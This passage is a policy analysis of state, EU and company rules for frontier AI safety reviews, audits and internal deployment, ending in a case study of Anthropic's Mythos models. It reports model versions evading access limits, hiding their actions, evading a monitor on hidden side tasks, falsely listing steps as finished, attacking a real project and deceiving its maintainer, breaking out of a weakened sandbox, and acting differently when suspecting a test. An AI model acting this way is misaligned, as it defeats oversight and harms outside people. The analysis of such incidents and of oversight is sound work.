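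The office can also do more with internal-use summaries than its California counterpart. It may pass them to other government bodies at its discretion, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports among states through an existing platform for financial regulators. If New York did this, officials in a state with no frontier AI law could learn about a model before its developer announced it.

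### What an Illinois auditor must examine

Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or ninety days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026) calls this the only requirement for third-party audits in any US AI law. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The act does not specify whether a firm that also sells the company safety tests has a forbidden financial interest. This matters because the field has few qualified people.

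The company must give the auditor all the materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not expressly provide for access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to rerun a test would have to argue that the model is among the necessary "materials". The strength of that argument depends on the purpose of the audit.

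The act calls for an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as an audit of compliance with the framework requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) predicts that companies will have to show that their processes are "actually operating as intended". Both describe a procedural audit, which could pass a review that ran as intended but reached the wrong answer.

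Other parts of the act give auditors some reason to judge whether a company's conclusions about risk are sound. The audited section bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if a company has published a claim that its safeguards are adequate, the auditor may have to ask whether the claim was reasonable. The act also allows federal rules to replace its own if they require equivalent audits, which it describes as audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests that legislators expected auditors to look at the quality of the assessment. But the audit provision never states that duty, and these passages are a weak basis for inferring it, so cautious auditors will probably check only procedure.

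A draft of New York's RAISE Act on the State Senate's website required an annual audit in much the same language as Illinois's, but legislators removed it before the bill passed. That audit would have gone further than Illinois's because the section it covered also banned deployment that posed an unreasonable risk, so the auditor could not have certified compliance without considering whether the risk was unreasonable. The draft also required the company's safety protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. Illinois has no such requirement, so its auditors may be given frameworks too vague to check.

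Within thirty days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions for them. The abandoned New York draft would have allowed only redactions required by federal law in that case.

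### One finding under two kinds of audit

Suppose a company's framework requires a safety committee to review every new model before most employees can use it. The framework also requires special safeguards for any model that can break into five or more of twenty practice networks. In March 2028 the company tests a new model, which breaks into two networks and refuses to attack nine others. The committee meets on March 8, reads the test report, records that the model is below the threshold and approves it with ordinary access controls. Staff begin using it on March 10.

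An auditor who checks the procedure asks for the minutes, the test report and the date on which access opened. If the committee met before the decision, had the test results and applied the framework's threshold, the auditor finds that the company substantially complied.

An auditor who checks the conclusion also asks whether the result supports it. Because of the nine refusals, this auditor has the test repeated on a helpful-only version of the model, and that version breaks into seven networks. The model was above the threshold all along, and ordinary access controls were not enough. The auditor finds the conclusion unsound and recommends restricting access until the committee reviews the model again.

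If the company had added one sentence to its framework promising to test helpful-only versions, the procedural auditor would have found the same fault, as a breach of that promise. That would have removed much of the difference between the audits. A company is likely to publish one framework for all three states, so New York's requirement of detail could make Illinois's audits stronger. But a company that fears bad findings has a reason to promise as little as New York will accept.

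Neither auditor can order the company to stop using the model. The attorney general can sue for a fine if the company broke its framework or misled the public, and the published report may supply the evidence.

### Objections and replies

As written, the California, New York and Illinois laws give little support to industry's usual complaint that state AI laws conflict, because their remaining differences mostly add duties. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours, for example, also meets California's 15-day deadline. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York technology industry group, welcomed the RAISE Act's alignment with California's law as a step toward reducing "patchwork policy". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. Conflict is more likely to come from interpretation,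 for instance if DIGIT measured extensive use by headcount and an Illinois court measured it by computing time.

The lack of agreed standards is a harder problem. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from financial auditing, where accountants have long had detailed rules about what counts as sufficient evidence. Frontier AI safety has no comparable rules, and the act does not specify any. Two auditors could therefore examine the same review and disagree without either making a mistake. Supporters of audits can reply that without them, companies would judge themselves. California's expert working group, whose report MultiState quotes, called independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". The act also requires auditors to disclose their methods, which should help standards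 develop, and gives them until 2028 to prepare.

This objection is much stronger against auditing conclusions than against auditing procedure. AEI's October 2026 comparison of the three laws favors mandated transparency partly because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. A procedural audit extends that idea, since it checks a company against its own framework. An auditor of conclusions needs an outside standard for how much safety is enough, and any such standard could quickly go out of date.

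The audit also comes after the decision. If the company in the example hired its auditor in October 2028 and received the report on January 15, 2029, it would have until February 14 to publish, eleven months after staff began using the model. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, said it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Her House counterpart, Daniel Didech, compared it to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. Air travel rules are stricter than the act on timing, because regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers.

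The better defense of annual audits is that companies reuse the same review procedure, so a fault found in January can be corrected before the next model. A committee that expects an auditor to read its minutes may also ask harder questions. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so at least two of the companies that will be audited considered the burden acceptable. But an annual audit doesn't protect the public from the first serious mistake. The first year's audit in Illinois will also have little to examine, because the state's framework and audit duties begin on the same day.

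## The EU code of practice: deciding in writing whether risk is acceptable

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice may go ahead with a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable, and it must justify that decision in a report to a regulator. California's SB 53 has no such rule. The code is voluntary, but it sets out a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

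### How the code connects to the Act

The AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that the most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Kodama and Chen put the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They note that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can grant a waiver. Article 55 requires the companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it gives little detail on how to do so.

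The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for deciding in writing whether a model's risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission and published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, and Meta has declined to sign.

Meta still has to obey the Act. Companies that don't sign the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". According to the Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, they can do this by comparing their own measures with the code's. Under the guidelines, they may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about what they do. Signing therefore makes compliance easier to prove. But the code states that following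 it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could decide that a signatory completed every step and still broke the Act. The code is not itself law, and a fine would have to be based on a breach of the Act.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict access to the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, 3% is $300 million, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

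### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory starts by writing a framework, as in California, but the code specifies more of its contents. The company must define risk tiers, describe the safeguards required at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

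For each model, the company then identifies the risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or powerful decision-makers. California's law does not list manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios describing how each could lead to harm.

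The analysis combines tests of the model with outside information, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts. The company uses these to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model with acceptable risks or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

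Next, the company compares the results with its tiers, which are levels of capability that it has defined in advance. Tiers must be measurable, and for each compulsory risk there must be at least one that the model has not reached. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model reaches the tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Under this example framework, before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR offers these as illustrations and warns that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

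A model that reaches a tier can still be acceptable. The company needs the safeguards it has assigned to that tier, and has to judge whether the risk that remains after applying them is acceptable.

The company must apply a safety margin to this judgment to allow for improvements in the model after testing, abilities the testers missed, and safeguards that someone might bypass or switch off. Suppose a company adopts METR's tier and finds that its new model solves five-hour challenges half the time, which seems well below the tier. If the testers missed some of the model's ability and the true figure is 25% higher, it can handle challenges of six and a quarter hours. If better tools then add another 40%, it can handle eight and three-quarter hours, which is above the tier. A company that makes these allowances needs the stronger safeguards now, while one that allows only 10% for each arrives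 at about six hours and does not need them yet. The code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not set its size, so two companies with identical test results can reach opposite decisions.

The company must find each risk acceptable, and the overall risk as well. Several risks that are each acceptable could together be too high, but the code gives no method for adding them up.

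Finally, the company decides whether to proceed. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before going further. It may have to cancel or restrict the release, or withdraw a model already on sale. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and decision. The decision does not require the AI Office's approval.

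The code does not specify who makes the final decision, but it describes an arrangement that satisfies its rules on responsibility. A board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do this and must not also run research or products. An audit function reports to the board on whether the process is adequate. Because of this separation, at least one senior person has reason to object and is not responsible for meeting a launch date.

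### What the AI Office receives

The company sets out its reasoning in a model report. The central part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also list the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, because doing so in advance makes it harder to dismiss unfavorable evidence later. Finally, it must explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

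The same report contains the evidence, including all relevant test results, the methods behind them, the safeguards and their known limits, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official who reads them might notice that a model failed a hacking test because it refused to try. The report also covers how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

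The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to fifteen business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore not see the test results until three weeks after customers get the model. The public receives only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

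A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. New training, new tools or a new kind of use can be enough. So can a serious incident or near miss involving "the model or a similar model", so one company's accident can require its competitors to re-examine their own models. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must repeat the full assessment and finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models on the market, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model's abilities have not changed, a more capable replacement is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

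Unlike SB 53, the code also requires the company to keep track of the key decisions in its risk management so that it can show them to the AI Office on request.

### A model that only employees use

The AI Act applies to a general-purpose model once a company places it on the EU market. It does not directly address a model that only the company's own staff use. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary revised in May 2026, Pistillo (2025) calls the question open but argues that the Act can cover most internal use.

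The wording of Article 2, which defines the Act's scope, is the main obstacle. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model combined with the software and tools that let people use it. The Act covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. For models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. A company can reasonably argue that legislators left internal models out. It can also rely on the Act's exclusion of research and prototype models.

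Pistillo's most persuasive reply relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. Employees usually use a model through a coding agent or a chat tool that can reach the company's files. On this reading, giving such a tool to staff in the EU puts a system into service, so the model inside it is placed on the market and all the duties for models apply. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialized models but exempt those built on the most capable ones.

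Pistillo also considers the broader argument that "placing on the market" already includes supplying a model for use in the company's own business. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by listing a model "used for internal processes" as an example. But he concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and that a court might reject it for that reason.

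The argument from recital 97 has weaknesses too. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and a court that finds Article 2 clear might give the recital little weight. The recital also exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A tool that summarizes staff meetings would probably qualify. An agent that helps write the company's next commercial model is a harder case. The company would find it hard to argue that its engineers would have managed without the agent when AI leads a substantial share of the research, as Anthropic reported of Claude in August.

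Two exemptions for research could also apply. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because recital 25 treats research aimed at products separately. To distinguish scientific research from product research, he uses the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that improves the company's training methods. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, since some purely scientific projects are very large and a discovery made for science can end up in a product.

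Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. This clearly covers early experiments. The exemption ends when a company gives a system to its staff, if that counts as putting it into service. Otherwise, it could last until public release.

Where a model is used may matter more than any of this. The rule on own use refers to use "in the Union", and the largest signatories are American. A company that let only its California staff use a new model could argue strongly that it had not put the model into service in Europe. Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU, which could include research results sent to a European office. Sharing results in this way would be a weak basis for regulating a model that no one in Europe has used.

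### What the code adds before release

The law is clearer for a model that the company later releases. Under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and the company must assess risk continuously from then on, including before key decisions. Once the model reaches the EU market, the AI Office can therefore ask what the company did during development. A company that has not decided whether to release a model would be unwise to assume that the AI Office will never ask about this period.

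The code defines "use" to include a signatory's own use, and Measure 4.2 allows use only if the risk is acceptable. But the code requires the full assessment only before release and when certain later changes occur. Earlier in development, it calls for "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that the company chooses, which can include wider staff access but don't have to. A company therefore has to find the risks of internal use acceptable, but may be able to rely on much weaker evidence than it needs for release. METR's example closes most of this gap by requiring tests before new teams get access and before the model runs significant internal operations, and a full assessment whenever the model's abilities change materially.

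The company in the earlier example gives a model to most of its staff on March 10 and releases it on July 1. If it has signed the code, it should decide before March 10 that internal use is acceptable, perhaps after a set of automated tests. It does not have to send the AI Office a model report until July. That report must describe how the company has used the model, so the office will not learn about the internal use until then unless it asks sooner. If the company never releases the model, no report is due on the ordinary reading of the Act. Even a signatory could then argue that the code does not bind it, because the code is a means of complying with the Act and the Act does not apply.

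After release, a material change in how staff use the model can require an updated report and a new full assessment. The code is therefore weakest before release, when outsiders know least about the model.

### The first test of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, describes two of them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office had found the documents the companies voluntarily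 disclosed insufficient.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). For the unreleased model involved at Hugging Face, OpenAI could invoke the exemption for testing before release. That defense would be weaker for the other model if it was already on the EU market. Signatories to the code commit to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. This applies even if no one is hurt, so the code suits such an event better than California's definition of a critical safety incident does. Yet *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

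*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. On December 6 the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open that month. An investigation would probably force the Commission to take a position on internal testing, and a court challenge could produce the first binding interpretation.

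### How the code compares with California's law

SB 53 does not define adequacy, while the code requires a company to determine that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds. The company still chooses the threshold for acceptable risk, but it must set that threshold in advance and explain it.

The EU's AI Office also receives much more than California officials, who get summaries. It gets the full argument that the risk is acceptable, with test results and samples, and can demand more information or evaluate the model.

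California's law is stronger on internal use because its duties apply whether or not the company releases the model. In the March example, California could receive an internal-use summary on March 31, three months before the European report. The summary might be brief, but the company could not withhold it by arguing that the law does not apply.

### Who sets the tiers

Because each company writes its own tiers, it can set them to avoid restricting its models. A company might set its cyberattack tier at tasks that take an expert eight hours when real damage begins at four. It might also assign weak safeguards to a tier, or redefine the tier as a model approaches it. The code requires a tier above the model's current level but doesn't require a company to stop when a model reaches the highest one, so the company can keep adding tiers as its models improve. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour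 Demain, three organizations that work on AI policy, make a related criticism in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, the letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, including test results and computing power used.

The code's defenders can reply, as SB 53's can, that companies have most of the expertise and that fixed rules go out of date quickly. The code also limits companies' freedom by requiring them to justify their tiers, keep their frameworks at the state of the art, and log each change with the reason for it. The AI Office sees every signatory's framework, so it can ask why one company's threshold is twice as high as another's. Following the code does not prove compliance, so the AI Office can also reject a tier that a company has justified badly.

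This reply is convincing only if the office has the people to do the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They would have to judge frameworks and model reports from companies that release new models every few weeks, and rerun some of the tests. An official who can only read the report can tell whether the company's argument is consistent, but not whether the model belongs in the tier the company chose.

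## Anthropic's review of the Claude Mythos models

In February 2026, Anthropic delayed wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours while a team checked whether the model might act against the company. Anthropic then approved the model for its staff, and six weeks later published an account of what the check had missed. The account is a rare public record of a review before internal use, and no law clearly required Anthropic to publish it.

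### Who assesses, who challenges and who decides

Two documents govern Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of good practice. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow this framework. Breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy would not violate that requirement, but falsely telling the public that the company had kept it could violate the ban on misleading statements.

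The documents also define catastrophe differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the compliance framework's definition uses nearly the same figures as SB 53's. The voluntary policy reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion would meet the compliance framework's definition but probably not the policy's. When Anthropic rates catastrophic risk as "low" under its policy, it is therefore not assessing the risk of catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

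Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, experts inside the company assess the risks and draft a risk report every three to six months. Colleagues challenge the draft by looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead.

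The board normally receives the report, the decision and the internal criticism after the decision has been made. So does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to be independent of the company's investors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. The board also approves changes to the policy and gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations.

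A risk report must cover an internal model if the company determines that the model's risks of sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. This includes, at a minimum, any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If the company determines this between reports, it must publish an analysis within thirty days. The next report must also discuss whether the decision to use the model internally still seems reasonable. SB 53 does not require this discussion.

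None of these duties has to be met before staff start using the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve "relevant" deployment decisions, which may include internal ones. However, the policy sets no minimum evidence for that approval and does not mention the 24-hour check.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate AI research. Otherwise its executives weigh the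 risks against the benefits, so whether safeguards are adequate now depends more on their judgment than on a fixed standard.

### The 24-hour check

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that the company added a step. For 24 hours, only a small test group could use the model in tools that let it act on a computer, such as the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic based this restriction on what the model could do inside the company, and the word "extensively", which SB 53 does not define, could plausibly be read the same way.

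Specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen quick lines of testing at once. They used software to probe the model's behavior in many simulated situations, and tested a version with its internal signs of suspecting a test suppressed. They also looked for hidden abilities and ran the model on a week of real requests from Anthropic's coding work. Security staff tried to get it to steal model weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys.

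The model refused to steal anything. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders, whose own teams stood to gain from the model, reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block. Wider internal use began on February 24.

Some results were less reassuring. Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks undetected by a monitor. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, and it sometimes listed invented steps as finished. These results matter for adequacy because Anthropic was relying on monitoring to catch whatever the tests missed. The company judged that such behavior was harder to spot but still detectable.

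During the internal use that followed, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. These versions got around access limits, exposed internal material or disrupted other people's work, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic concluded that the versions were trying to finish their assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goals. It changed the training and considered the risk manageable, but admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them.

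Part of the explanation is that the model's typical behavior had improved. It looked safer than earlier models in tests of its inclinations, but it could do much more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaved. The worst incidents also happened in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate with testing software. A small test group could not reproduce the variety of real internal work, and the short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

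Rare behavior is hard to find in a short test. Anthropic saw attempts at concealment in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 interactions would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. It would need about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance.

A longer check of the same kind would therefore have helped only a little. Monitoring of real use found the problems, so the check needed to examine the monitoring as closely as the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the 24-hour check an important and overlooked detail. It notes that Anthropic acknowledges in a separate report on the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), that the most concerning behavior emerged only later. Anthropic still considers the check worthwhile and plans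 to repeat it for future models, with practice runs beforehand and more tests inside the tools staff use.

The first public analysis of the model's risks appeared on April 7, 42 days after wider internal use began. If the current thirty-day rule had applied and Anthropic had decided on the first day of that use that the model was significantly riskier than its predecessors, the analysis would have been due on March 26. But the thirty days start only when the company decides this, so it largely controls the deadline.

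### A release limited to defenders

Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Largely for this reason, Anthropic limited the April release to organizations that maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing, whose terms restrict them to cybersecurity work. The same abilities can help attackers and defenders, so limiting access, which was the main mitigation, gave defenders a chance to fix flaws first.

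The voluntary policy did not require this restriction, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision did not stem from the policy. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking. The compliance framework does cover cyberattacks, but the company attributed the decision to the model's abilities and did not cite a rule. If executives made this choice freely, they could choose differently next time without breaking a promise.

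Anthropic also wrote that the model "has not been released", but the partners' access counted as deployment under SB 53. The company therefore had to publish a transparency report. It published a system card of more than 200 pages.

Anthropic revised its biological weapons threshold after assessing Mythos Preview. At the time of the assessment, its policy set the threshold at "significant help" to expert-backed teams trying to make new kinds of weapons. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help, because they make skilled people more productive in general. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold as intended, and said it would probably revise the wording. In May, it changed the threshold to cover models that can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need.

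The new definition is probably better, since the old one could cover almost any useful research tool. Separate evidence also supported the conclusion. Outside experts found the model good at combining published knowledge but weak at judging which new approaches were feasible, and in a trial with biology PhDs, no participant produced a plan without critical flaws. Even so, a threshold only weakly constrains a company that can rewrite it once a model meets its wording.

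### The same model with and without safeguards

Two months later, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. When a customer asks Fable 5 about certain topics, including some in cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards removed. Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

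Without safeguards, the June model was at least as dangerous as Mythos Preview, so the different decision depended on the mitigations. This is a reasonable use of an adequacy test. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless ones. That percentage measures inconvenience to customers, not how often a determined attacker gets past them. An attacker who gets past the safeguards has access to much of what Mythos 5 can do.

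For sixteen days, the system card for this model gave two ratings of its alignment risk. The summary described the risk as "low" and a later section called it "very low", until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25 to match the later section. Anthropic's approval also did not guarantee that a model would stay available. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentions that government directives had led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models.

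### The July test and the higher risk rating

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test and tried to deceive its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute reported no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

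The attack rate did not fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This suggests that the model did not attack only because it took the situation for a simulation. When the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. A model's stated views are therefore weak evidence of how it will act when pursuing a goal.

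The test is weak evidence about Fable 5's safeguards against misuse, because comparable safeguards were off. It is more relevant to people who use the model without such safeguards, including approved partners, outside testers and possibly Anthropic's own staff. In those cases, adequate protection depends on containing and monitoring the model, and in this test the model could reach the open internet. Anthropic has since added monitoring, strengthened its training and testing environments, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Those requirements are sensible, but they also give Anthropic more control over how outsiders test its models.

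In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of uncertainty. Allowing for unknown errors is good practice. But Anthropic attached no numbers to the ratings and did not slow development broadly in response.

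The August report also covered Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes a description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The public learned of Model 2 only because the voluntary policy goes further than SB 53. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on reviews before internal deployment, which suggests that the February experiment has become a regular part of the process.

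### The rating for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as in June, with Fable 5.2 open to all users and Mythos 5.2 available to organizations that pass verification. Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
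|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Selected partners | Very low, but higher than before |
| June | Fable 5 | All customers, with safeguards | Very low |
| June | Mythos 5 | Selected partners | Very low |
| August | Model 2 | No release planned | Low |
| November | Fable 5.2 | All customers, with safeguards | Low |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Verified organizations | Low |

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the results of a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model.

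The newer model was much less likely to use an opening when the testers left one. The rate fell from 39% to 3.1%, which is too large a drop to dismiss as a minor variation, and this kind of behavior had caused trouble earlier in the year. The result does not show whether a properly built sandbox would contain a model that tried to escape. The 3.1% figure is also not a direct estimate of the rate in ordinary work, where most tasks offer no such opening.

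### When the model suspects a test

The same figures are harder to interpret if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

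In April, Anthropic had looked for signs inside Mythos Preview that it was privately considering this possibility, and found them in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. The company argued that this rate was low enough for the tests, together with other evidence, to give a reasonably complete picture of the model's behavior. The 29% and 96% figures come from different methods and tests, so they do not measure a trend. But Anthropic's argument depended on a low rate, so it does not hold at 96%.

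The measured improvement could occur even if the model behaved no better when it didn't suspect a test. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 96% also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test and that the model behaved perfectly whenever it considered that it might be in a test. All the violations would then come from the other 4% of scenarios. The model would have to break the rules in about 78% of those to produce an overall rate of 3.1%. If it broke them in 39%, the rate measured for Mythos 5, the overall rate would be only about 1.6%.

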